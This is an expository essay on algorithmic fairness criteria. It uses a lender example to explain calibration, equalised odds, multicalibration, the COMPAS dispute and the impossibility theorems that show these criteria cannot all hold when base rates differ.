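*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) stresses that a predictor is counterfactually fair only relative to the true causal model, which the lender can only approximate. Data can't fully determine that model. In the example above, everyone in group A with a job would also have had one in group B. Suppose instead that employers hire the two groups for entirely different kinds of work, so that nobody employed as a member of one group would have had a job as a member of the other. Then the 50 people with jobs in group B would all be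 among the 75 who are unemployed in group A, and the unemployed applicant's chance of having a job in group B would be two in three instead of one in three.

Both models predict that 25% of group A and 50% of group B have jobs. An experiment that randomly assigned people to groups would find the same percentages, if anyone could run it. Kusner and colleagues accept that the models' assumptions are generally untestable and call such models provisional. A lender could check whether its conclusions hold under several plausible models.

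People also disagree about what it means to change someone's race. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that the criterion implicitly assumes that a person's other properties stay the same. A woman born into another racial group might have had different parents, schools and neighbours, and it is unclear how much could change before she would be a different person. If those experiences are part of what race is, you can't change her race while holding them fixed.

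Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. For example, researchers have randomly changed the names on job applications to alter the race employers perceive. This reply works well for a single decision by an employer or a loan officer, but it is less convincing when the model must estimate how someone's whole life would have gone.

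### Fairness for many overlapping groups

Many smaller groups lie between broad groups and single individuals, and a model can treat them badly while passing every test on the broad ones. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. A model that flags all the black men and white women, but nobody else, flags half of each race and half of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity for both traits.

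Checking every combination of traits quickly becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no traits already define 1,024 groups. An analyst also cannot require equal treatment for every possible group, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore require parity only for groups that a fixed type of rule can pick out, such as "women over 50". They multiply each group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and the result must stay below a limit. This reduces the influence of chance differences in tiny groups. It also gives small minorities less protection, since a gap of 40 percentage points for 1% of applicants counts the same as a gap of 0.8 points for half of them.

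An auditor can find the worst-treated group without checking each one by turning the search into a prediction problem. For demographic parity, the auditor looks for a simple rule that uses protected traits to predict whom the tool flags. If such a rule does better than chance, the group it picks out is flagged at an unusual rate. For false positive rates, the auditor does the same using only people who would have repaid.

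Kearns and colleagues build this into training as a game between a Learner and an Auditor. The Learner proposes a model, the Auditor finds the group with the largest violation, and the Learner adjusts the model to reduce it. After many rounds, the final model is a random mixture of the Learner's proposals. On a dataset about communities and crime, the method roughly equalised false positive rates across groups defined by 18 protected attributes, and the model still made useful predictions.

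Kearns and colleagues also prove that no efficient auditor is likely to find the worst violation in every case. Ordinary learning methods often do well in practice, but a violation may exist even when they find none. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for making models fair often satisfied conditions on single traits but left substantial violations for combinations of traits.

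#### Calibration for every group an auditor can find

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) extends calibration in a similar way. Under *multicalibration*, scores must be approximately calibrated within every sufficiently large group that a chosen class of rules can identify. Among people in such a group with a score of 0.2, about 20% should default. The groups can overlap and don't have to involve protected traits.

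Multicalibration rules out the lazy lender from the previous section, who satisfies ordinary calibration by giving everyone in group A a score of 0.5. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues corrects such scores with repeated audits:

1. For each group and each score, compare the score with the share of people who actually defaulted.
2. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, move those people's scores towards the observed share.
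3. Repeat until no group fails.

Suppose the 500 people in group A who have held the same job for two years default at a rate of 20%. Their score of 0.5 is too high, so the audit lowers it to 0.2. The other 500 default at a rate of 80%, so a later round raises their score to 0.8. The average squared error in group A falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Each large enough correction reduces the error, so the process ends, and multicalibration need not make scores less accurate.

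The hard part is again finding a failing group when there are too many groups to list. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes a weaker condition, *multiaccuracy*, which only compares each group's average score with that group's overall rate of the outcome. The lazy lender would also fail this condition if the audit included people with steady jobs as a group.

A multicalibrated tool can still have unequal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with the example of a forecast that gives one city an 80% chance of rain each day and another city 20%. Over ten days, it rains eight times in the first city and twice in the second. The first city's mayor could complain that the forecast gave far too high a chance of rain on the days that stayed dry, but nobody could have told in advance which days those would be. The lender can likewise tell a creditworthy applicant it refuses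 that nobody could have known in advance that she would repay. This is a good answer only if the lender couldn't have learned more about her, for instance by asking for her record of paying rent.

### Which information people think a model may use

People often judge a model's inputs before they know its results. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans whether it was fair to base bail decisions on ten kinds of information that COMPAS uses. Among the 196 recruited on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges and 94% the defendant's own criminal history. Only 26% thought it fair to use the criminal history of family and friends, and 21% education and behaviour at school. A majority judged five of the ten inputs unfair, although none of the five was race or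 sex.

Respondents also rated each input on eight properties, using a seven-point scale. The researchers then estimated how much one extra point on each property changed the odds that a respondent would call the input fair:

| Property of the input | Odds of "fair" multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Relevant to the decision | 2.47 |
| Causes the predicted outcome | 1.29 |
| Reliable | 1.27 |
| Within the person's control | 1.18 |
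| Private | 0.95 |
| Can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |
| Can harm legally protected groups | No clear effect |
| Results from belonging to a protected group | No clear effect |

Control mattered less than people's dislike of rewards for luck would suggest. A single formula based on the eight ratings correctly predicted about 88% of the fairness judgments in the Mechanical Turk sample. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason in similar ways but disagree about the facts, especially about causes. This disagreement is a problem for counterfactual fairness because a lender can't expect the public to agree on a causal diagram.

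Michele Albach's *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (2021) tested whether these results hold outside criminal justice by surveying 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers about bail, child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. The eight properties predicted between 78% and 88% of fairness judgments, depending on the domain, with the highest share for loans. A formula fitted to one domain predicted judgments in the others with about 80% accuracy.

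Relevance alone often predicted fairness judgments as well as all eight properties together. This could tell us little if respondents used "relevant" to mean "fair", so Albach ran another survey that asked whether the input would make decisions more accurate. In most domains, the answer was still the best single predictor. This suggests that many people accept an input if they think it improves accuracy, but doesn't prove it, because someone who already dislikes an input may be quick to doubt that it improves accuracy.

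Harm to protected groups had no clear effect in the 2018 survey, but people may still care about it. Albach describes an earlier survey in which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told respondents what an input would do. Support for using the input rose slightly when the researchers said it made predictions more accurate, and fell noticeably when they said it made black people more likely to be rated high risk. Respondents in the 2018 survey may not have thought of such harm, or may not have believed that a particular input caused it.

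Albach found that only five of 504 possible links between demographic traits and fairness judgments were statistically significant. But the importance of accuracy was less consistent across groups. It was no longer the best predictor of fairness judgments about hospital care when Albach excluded white respondents, or about insurance when Albach excluded men.

Politics made more of a difference. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans about eight inputs to bail decisions. Very conservative respondents rated the inputs about one point fairer on a seven-point scale than very liberal ones did, according to the researchers' model, but respondents across the political spectrum ranked them in nearly the same order. On average, respondents thought it unfair to use age, sex or race. The researchers didn't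 tell them whether using these traits would make predictions more accurate or prevent a mistake like the red-car insurer's, so the survey can't show whether people would still object if it did.

Experience of the system also seemed to matter. Respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records at least 0.7 points less fair than those who hadn't. Only about 48 people in the sample had attended one, so the estimate is rough, but it gives a lender reason to survey people who have been refused a loan as well as the general public.

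## Checking which criteria can hold together

The lender's tool satisfies predictive parity but not equalised odds, and no adjustment can make it satisfy both as long as the groups default at different rates and the tool refuses some people who would have repaid. Researchers in testing found similar conflicts in the 1970s, but computer scientists mostly learned about them from the dispute over COMPAS.

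### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, developed by the company Northpointe, gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. They counted people as reoffenders if the police arrested them for a new offence within two years, and they treated any score above 4 as flagging a risk of reoffending.

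| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51% | 966 / 2,454 = 39% |
| Share flagged | 2,174 / 3,696 = 59% | 854 / 2,454 = 35% |
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532 / 1,901 = 28% | 461 / 966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Among those who did, it had failed to flag white defendants far more often than black ones. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that flagged defendants of both races reoffended at about the same rate.

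Both sides were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the two claims on ProPublica's data and found that COMPAS had roughly equal predictive values at ProPublica's threshold and every higher one, but unequal error rates at every threshold. Some critics thought ProPublica's threshold was too low and wanted to flag only scores above 7, but the error rates are unequal there too.

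However, Northpointe's reply covers only the people COMPAS flagged. Among those it didn't flag, 35% of black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended, so the flags come closer to satisfying predictive parity than sufficiency.

Chouldechova also calculates how unequal error rates could affect sentences. Suppose a judge gives every flagged defendant the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum, which is a year shorter. Black defendants who would not reoffend would then serve about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend.

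The base rates of 51% and 39% depend on the outcome and the sample. *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) reports 54% and 40% for a smaller test sample from the same county, where the second group is everyone who isn't African American. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) finds that a mistake with a cut-off date left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's dataset. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

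The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the second only from people who did. It does change the positive predictive value, the share of flagged defendants who reoffend, because that is calculated from both groups. If the overall error rates stayed exactly the same, this share would fall from 61% to about 52%. The figures below are ProPublica's originals.

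### Where the gap in false positives comes from

Chouldechova explains the dispute with an equation that holds for any group and any tool that flags people. The group has N people and a base rate of p.

1. In this group pN people would default. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate, so there are pN(1 − FNR) true positives.
2. A share PPV (the positive predictive value) of all flags are correct and 1 − PPV are wrong. For every true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives.
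3. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing it by (1 − p)N, the number of people who would repay, gives the false positive rate.

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The lender's tool has a positive predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups, so the last two factors are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.8. Only the first factor differs:

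- Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%
- Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%

So if two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only real exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is zero in every group and its false negative rates can also be equal. For example, a lender could refuse only people who are certain to default and miss half the defaulters in each group, though few lenders can be that sure about anyone.

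Unequal base rates explain only part of the gap in ProPublica's data, where the false positive rate for black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. If predictive values and false negative rates had been equal across the two groups, the equation would give a ratio of about 1.6. The rest of the gap arose mainly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

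Another measure shows a disparity in the same direction. *The impossibility of “fairness”* (Miconi, 2017) compares the number of people flagged with the number who reoffended, which is Thorndike's rule restated in terms of failure. COMPAS flagged 14% more black defendants than reoffended, but 12% fewer white defendants than reoffended.

Miconi proves that equalising this ratio conflicts with both equalised odds and sufficiency when base rates differ, and treats the COMPAS figures as an example. But predictive parity alone doesn't force the ratio to differ between groups. The lender's tool flags exactly as many people in each group as would default, and its predictive values and false negative rates are equal across groups. Miconi mentions that such combinations are possible, and warns against using the theorems to excuse obvious injustice.

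### What happens when the lender forces rates to be equal

The lender can choose which rates to equalise, and the cost lands on different people each time.

| What the lender equalises | Flagged (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | False negative rate (A, B) | Positive predictive value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 500, 200 | 20%, 5% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 80% |
| Both error rates | 500, 320 | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 50% |
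| False positive rate and predictive value | 125, 200 | 5%, 5% | 80%, 20% | 80%, 80% |
| Share flagged, at 500 each | 500, 500 | 20%, 37.5% | 20%, 0% | 80%, 40% |
| Share flagged and predictive value | 200, 200 | 8%, 5% | 68%, 20% | 80%, 80% |

To satisfy equalised odds with error rates of 20%, the lender must wrongly refuse 160 of the 800 people in group B who would repay. It still refuses 160 people who would default, so only half of its refusals in group B are correct. The change means refusing 120 more creditworthy people in group B, without benefiting anyone in group A.

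A better tool could bring group A's false positive rate down to 5% instead. But then 400 of the 425 people it flags in group A would default, a predictive value of 94%, while group B's would still be 80%.

The lender could equalize false positive rates and keep predictive parity by flagging only 125 of the 500 people it now flags in group A and accepting the others. It would reject fewer creditworthy applicants, but it would also lend to 400 of the group's 500 defaulters.

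If the lender flags 500 people in each group, at least 300 of the flags in group B must be wrong, however good the tool is, because only 200 people in that group would default. The table shows the best case, in which exactly 300 are wrong. If the lender flags 200 people in each group instead, it must miss at least 300 defaulters in group A.

#### Demographic parity and the other criteria

The share of a group that a tool flags is

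p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where TPR, the true positive rate, is 1 − FNR. Bargh and colleagues use this to prove that demographic parity and equalised odds conflict. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the difference between their shares flagged is

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the tool is as likely to flag someone who would repay as someone who would default, so it predicts default no better than chance.

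McNamara points out that equalised odds makes the gap in refusal rates between groups smaller than the gap in their base rates. If both error rates are 20%, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is 0.6, so a 30-point gap in base rates becomes an 18-point gap in refusal rates (50% against 32%). People who defend equalised odds because it preserves real differences between groups may not expect this.

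The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights uses a framework that calls for a check of demographic parity when an organisation uses profiling to select people for closer investigation. Bargh and colleagues want organisations to compare base rates before relying on that check, because forcing equal selection rates can make the error rates unequal without anyone noticing.

Demographic parity also conflicts with sufficiency when two groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the average of the default rates among its flagged and unflagged members, weighted by the share of the group in each category. Sufficiency requires both default rates to be the same in the two groups, and demographic parity requires the same share to be flagged, so if both criteria hold, the base rates must be equal.

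Predictive parity applies only to flagged people, so it can hold alongside demographic parity, as in the last row of the table. The drawback in that example is that 42.5% of the people the lender accepts in group A would default, compared with 5% in group B.

### The same conflict for scores

One might hope that the conflict disappears when the lender uses the scores themselves, which carry more information than flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it doesn't. They consider calibration within groups together with two further conditions:

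- *Balance for the negative class*: people for whom the outcome does not occur have the same average score in every group.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people for whom the outcome does occur have the same average score in every group.

The balance conditions extend equal false positive and false negative rates to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that all three conditions can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly.

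McNamara gives a proof that needs only elementary probability, and it takes a few lines when written in terms of average scores. Suppose all three conditions hold. By the balance conditions, defaulters have an average score m₁ in both groups, and people who would repay have an average score m₀ in both groups. A group with base rate p therefore has an average score of

p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

Calibration makes this average equal to p, because the scores in a calibrated group add up to the number of people who default. So

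p_A = p_A × m₁ + (1 − p_A) × m₀
p_B = p_B × m₁ + (1 − p_B) × m₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B) × (m₁ − m₀)

Either the base rates are equal, or m₁ − m₀ = 1. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the second case requires perfect prediction, with every defaulter scored 1 and everyone else scored 0.

The lender's calibrated scores are 0.8 for flagged people, 0.2 for the rest of group A and 0.05 for the rest of group B. People who would repay have an average score of 0.32 in group A and about 0.09 in group B, so the scores fail balance for the negative class by a wide margin. The averages for defaulters are much closer, at 0.68 in group A and 0.65 in group B.

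Equal base rates make it possible to meet the three conditions, but don't guarantee it. A lender could always meet them by giving everyone the same score, but that score would be useless, and a more informative one might still have unequal errors. The theorem applies to any way of producing scores, including a loan officer's judgment, so replacing the model with a person would not avoid the conflict.

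Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which the closer a score comes to meeting all three conditions, the closer the situation must be to perfect prediction or equal base rates. Calibration conflicts with demographic parity more directly, because calibrated scores average to each group's base rate and so can't have the same distribution in groups with different base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, a score that is neither perfect nor uninformative can satisfy at most one of demographic parity, equalised odds and sufficiency.

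### How much unfairness has to remain

These theorems establish that some violation must exist, but a lender also needs to know how large it will be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer this for any score that is calibrated for all applicants taken together, even if it isn't calibrated within each group. Their identity adds up three kinds of gap between groups A and B:

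- b₀, the difference in average score among people who would repay,
- b₁, the difference in average score among people who would default,
- c(s), the difference in default rates among people with score s.

Each gap has a weight, which is the share of all applicants it concerns, multiplied by the fraction of those applicants who belong to A and the fraction who belong to B. A gap counts for more when it affects many people and both groups are well represented. The weighted total is fixed:

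w₀b₀ + w₁b₁ + Σ w(s)c(s) = MSE × [P(G = A | Y = 1) − P(G = A | Y = 0)]

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between a person's score and their outcome, where the outcome is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The term in brackets is group A's share of the defaulters minus its share of the people who would repay. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the *total unfairness budget*.

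The lazy lender scores everyone at their group's base rate, which is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The mean squared error is 0.25 in group A and 0.16 in group B, or 0.205 overall. Group A contains 500 of the 700 defaulters (71.4%) and 500 of the 1,300 people who would repay (38.5%), a difference of about 0.330. The right-hand side is therefore 0.205 × 0.330, or about 0.0676.

On the left, the calibration gaps contribute zero because no score occurs in both groups. Both balance gaps are 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The weight for people who would repay is 0.65 × 0.385 × 0.615 = 0.154, and the weight for defaulters is 0.35 × 0.714 × 0.286 = 0.071. Multiplying the sum of these weights by 0.3 gives about 0.0676 again.

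The same calculation for other scores shows how the total changes:

| Scores | Mean squared error | From balance | From calibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 for everyone | 0.228 | 0 | 0.0750 | 0.0750 |
| 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B | 0.205 | 0.0676 | 0 | 0.0676 |
| 0.8 if flagged, otherwise 0.108 | 0.118 | 0.0160 | 0.0231 | 0.0391 |
| 0.8 if flagged, otherwise 0.2 for A and 0.05 for B | 0.115 | 0.0379 | 0 | 0.0379 |

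The last two rows differ only in whether the lender uses group membership for the people it doesn't flag. Ignoring group membership for them more than halves the imbalance but makes the scores miscalibrated and slightly increases the total. A more accurate score always has a smaller total.

The proof splits up C, the covariance between default and membership of group A, which measures how strongly the two go together. C equals the calibration part of the total plus the covariance between score and group. The covariance between score and group equals the balance part plus d × C, where d is the average score of defaulters minus the average score of everyone else. The total is therefore (1 − d) × C, which Elzayn and Goldin show is equal to the right-hand side of the identity. For the scores 0.5 and 0.2, C is 0.075 and d is 0.099, which again gives 0.0676. The total is zero in Kleinberg and colleagues'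 two exceptions, because a perfect score makes d equal to 1 and equal base rates make C equal to zero.

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are better seen as complements than as rivals. This is right about the weighted sum of fairness gaps, but gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so a small sum can hide two large violations. The weights come from the mathematics, not from a judgment about which gap does more harm. The sum also leaves out demographic parity, which a perfectly accurate score would violate whenever base rates differ.

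#### The benchmark experiments

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on four standard datasets: COMPAS and three others covering income, credit and bank marketing. They trained four types of model on a growing number of input variables. As the models became more accurate, the measured total shrank almost exactly as predicted. Because an identity has to hold, this result mainly shows that analysts can estimate the quantities well from ordinary amounts of data.

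A second, more informative experiment compared nine settings of methods from two widely used software libraries for making models fairer, plus a model with a built-in penalty for imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase another. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which made the total larger. When the researchers penalised imbalance among reoffenders in the COMPAS data, the imbalance among non-reoffenders grew until it changed sign. In some other datasets the two imbalances shrank together, so a lender can't assume its own data will behave like the COMPAS data.

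### Why a longer checklist doesn't settle the matter

Matsui Smola and Smola argue that a lender that can't satisfy every criterion also can't prove its tool fair by passing enough of them, because no finite list is sufficient. They call this result the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan "Gotta catch 'em all."

Suppose two groups of equal size have calibrated scores. Half of the first group score 0.2 and half 0.8, while half of the second group score 0.3 and half 0.7. Both groups have a base rate of 50% and an average score of 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 flags half of each. But a threshold of 0.75 flags half of the first group and nobody in the second. The lender could add equal flagging at 0.75 to its list of criteria, but another pair of groups would meet every criterion on the longer list and still differ in some other way.

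The theorem generalizes this. Many criteria require the average of some quantity, such as "1 if flagged, 0 if not", to be the same in both groups. Matsui Smola and Smola represent each criterion as a direction in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in that space. A tool satisfies a criterion when the arrow is at right angles to the criterion's direction. A nonzero arrow can be at right angles to every direction on a finite list, but the tool then fails a criterion that points along the arrow. Similar arguments cover error rates and calibration. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one doesn't require the groups to have different base rates.

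The argument relies on a strong assumption that groups are fully equal only when their data have the same distribution, so any difference counts as unfairness. If the groups were identical except that more people in one applied on Mondays, some criterion would fail, but nobody would have a complaint. Someone who holds the merit principle would also deny that a difference in effort is unfair. It seems justified to conclude only that passing a list of criteria doesn't rule out a further difference that someone could reasonably object to.

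The theorem also covers only two groups and excludes individual and causal criteria. If people can agree in advance on a limited family of criteria, such as all weighted sums of ten variables, ten checks are enough to certify the whole family. Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that the worst remaining difference shrinks as a lender adds the most informative checks, and in the COMPAS data it was too small to measure after two. However, those checks follow the main patterns of variation in the data, so they may not match any criterion that people would recognise as fairness.

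### Tolerating small gaps

The theorems apply most strictly to exact equality, which no institution needs. According to Elzayn and Goldin, Andrew Bell and colleagues found in 2023 that allowing small violations can make it feasible to satisfy several criteria at once, especially when the model performs well. The accounting identity explains why accuracy helps, since a more accurate model has less unfairness to distribute.

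Suppose the lender buys a better tool that still catches 400 defaulters in group A and 160 in group B, but wrongly refuses only 30 people in group A and 12 in group B. Both groups have a predictive value of 93% and a false negative rate of 20%. The false positive rate is 6% in group A and 1.5% in group B. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the tool satisfies both predictive parity and equalised odds.

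Whether this solves the problem depends on how the lender measures the gap. A creditworthy applicant in group A is still four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. A tolerance set as a ratio, like the four-fifths guideline for hiring, would lead to a different conclusion about the same decisions.

Tolerance is less helpful when one of the criteria is demographic parity. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that in each group

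TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in share flagged + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

With a base-rate gap of 30 points and a tolerance of five points for each term, TPR − FPR can be at most 0.10/0.30, or about 33 points. The difference for the lender's current tool is 60 points in group A and 75 in group B, so the tool would have to become much worse at telling defaulters from other applicants to meet these tolerances.

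### Calibrating the scores and adjusting the decisions

Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar found a way to combine calibration with equal error rates, using scores that are calibrated within groups and decisions based on those scores that have equal error rates across groups. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, note that Reich and Vijaykumar also worked out exactly when such scores exist.

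The lender could use scores that are calibrated within each group and still get equal error rates from a single threshold. It could keep group A's scores of 0.8 and 0.2. In group B, it could give a score of 0.5 to 320 people, of whom 160 would default, and a score of about 0.06 to the other 680, of whom 40 would default. Each score would match the default rate of the people in that group who receive it, and a threshold of 0.4 would produce false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups.

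This doesn't contradict the theorems, because neither predictive parity nor balance holds. Flagged people default at a rate of 80% in group A and 50% in group B, which is visible in the scores. The lender also loses information, because to create the score of 0.5 it must mix 192 of the people in group B it considers risky with 128 it considers safe, chosen at random. Geoff Pleiss and colleagues have also studied this kind of randomisation. The decisions are the same as when the lender forced the error rates to be equal, with 120 more creditworthy people refused in group B, but the scores still match actual default rates.

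### When people respond to the rule

All of these proofs treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty drop this assumption and let people decide whether to comply with a rule, for example by paying their taxes. Complying has a cost c, which varies from person to person, and a favourable decision is worth r, which they call the *stakes*. Compliance raises the chance of a favourable decision from FPR to TPR, where a "positive" now means a favourable decision. A person therefore complies if

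c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

In Penn and Patty's model, an institution can change a group's base rate, the share of its members who comply, by changing the stakes for that group. It first equalises the error rates by adding some randomness to its decisions, and then sets the stakes so that both groups comply at the same rate. With equal error rates and equal base rates, each cell of the confusion matrix contains the same share of each group, so predictive parity holds too. Penn and Patty prove that this is always possible in their model if the stakes can differ between groups.

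In one of their examples, the cost of complying follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in one group and on 1 in the other. Without incentives, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second comply. To raise the second group's rate to match the first group's 50%, the institution has to make a favourable decision worth more to members of the second group. If it were worth the same to both groups, a smaller share of the second group would comply.

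Equal stakes can produce equal compliance when the groups' costs overlap differently. If the first group's costs are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2, high enough stakes bring both groups to 84% compliance. In another example, the only equal stakes that equalise the groups penalise compliance, so both groups behave worse and compliance falls to 16%.

The lender could create unequal stakes by offering cheaper loans to group A than to group B, so that more people in group A have a reason to repay. An accepted applicant in group B could fairly ask why she pays more than someone who received the same decision. Penn and Patty present this as a new conflict for institutions, not as a recommendation. The method also works only if people can respond to the incentive. A borrower who defaults because she lost her job won't repay just because the loan was cheaper.

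### Outcomes that are not yes or no

The theorems also assume that the outcome either occurs or doesn't, but a lender may care about how much of each loan it loses. Elzayn and Goldin show that when the outcome is an amount like this, calibration and balance can hold together without perfect prediction or equal averages.

In their example, translated to lending, losses are spread evenly between 0% and 100% of the loan. The lender knows only whether each applicant's loss will be above or below 50%, and it predicts 75% for those above and 25% for those below. Group A makes up 90% of the people above 50% and 10% of those below, but within each range the two groups have the same distribution of losses. The predictions are calibrated because they are right on average for both groups. They are also balanced because two people with the same loss always get the same prediction. Both criteria hold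 even though the average loss is 70% in group A and 30% in group B.

This way around the conflict applies in few cases, because the lender has to know for certain whether each applicant's loss will be above half. If it recorded every loss above half as a default, it would be predicting default perfectly, which is one of Kleinberg and colleagues' exceptions.

Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the conflict returns when two conditions hold. The first is that group A's share of borrowers only rises, or only falls, as losses increase. The second is that average predictions never differ by more than the losses do. The example violates the second condition, since borrowers who lose 49% and 51% get predictions 50 points apart. Predictions usually understate differences between people, so many lenders who switch from predicting default to predicting losses will probably face the same conflict.

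## Matching criteria to moral principles

When base rates differ, a lender must give up some criteria to keep others, so it needs a reason for its choice. That reason can come from people's fairness principles, because each of the main criteria resembles a principle that many people accept.

| Principle | Closest criterion | Why they match | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Demographic parity | If everyone has an equal claim to a loan, no group should get fewer | Equal shares for groups allow large inequalities between people |
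| Merit | Equal error rates among people who would repay | People who would repay deserve the same chance of a loan | Repaying a loan isn't the same as deserving one |
| Like treatment of like cases | Individual fairness | Both compare one person with another | Someone must first decide who is alike |
| Equal meaning of evidence | Calibration within groups | A score of 0.2 stands for the same risk in every group | A calibrated score can ignore most of what matters about a person |
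| Need | No standard criterion | | Lenders predict default, not hardship |
| Voice | No standard criterion | | The confusion matrix has no place for a hearing |

### Where the matches fail

Most of these principles are about what a person should get, whereas group criteria compare rates between groups. If the lender refused 200 people in each group, it would satisfy demographic parity, but 400 people would go without a loan while 1,600 got one. Someone who wants everyone to get the same outcome would see little improvement.

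The merit principle has a similar problem. When the lender equalises both error rates at 20%, 120 people in group B lose loans they deserved and nobody in group A gains one. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that such problems arise because fairness concerns each individual's chances of harm and benefit, while the criteria concern probabilities for groups. A defender of the criteria can answer that nobody can observe one person's chances, so group rates are the best evidence available. That seems true, but it makes the rates a way of detecting unfairness rather than a definition of it.

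An analyst could write a criterion for need. It could require, for example, that among applicants with the same risk, poorer ones are refused no more often than richer ones. The lender would first have to collect data on hardship. Voice is harder to write as a formula because it depends on whether anyone listens to the applicant.

### Why the base rates differ

Whether a person who would default deserves a loan may depend on why she would default. Suppose 300 of the 500 future defaulters in group A would default only because employers pay group A less for the same work. With equal pay, 200 people would default in each group. If the tool flags these 300 people as often as it flags other defaulters, it refuses 240 of them. Adding the 100 people it already refuses wrongly, it refuses 340 of the 800 people in group A who would repay on fair wages, or 42.5%. The figure for group B is still 5%.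 The tool's decisions are the same as before, but the 300 people who would default only because of unequal pay are now considered to deserve loans.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe two beliefs of this kind. Both concern how a quality, such as an applicant's grit, relates to an institution's measurement of it, such as a survey result. Under the world view they call *what you see is what you get*, the measurements reflect the qualities accurately. Under *we're all equal*, the groups have the same qualities, so any difference between them in the measurements comes from how the qualities were measured. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that the underlying quality is typically unmeasurable, so people have to assume something about it.

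Each world view supports a different kind of criterion. If the measurements are accurate, it is fair to treat people with similar records similarly, and unfair to force the groups' results to match. If the groups are in fact equal, making their results match avoids discrimination, while treating similar records similarly carries the distortion in the measurements into the results.

Many real cases probably lie between the two world views. Suppose the recorded default rate in group A is 50% but the true rate is 35%, while the recorded rate of 20% in group B is correct. Equal refusal rates would then favour group A, and taking the records at face value would penalise it. Friedler and colleagues describe both failures, but neither world view helps the lender decide how large a correction to make.

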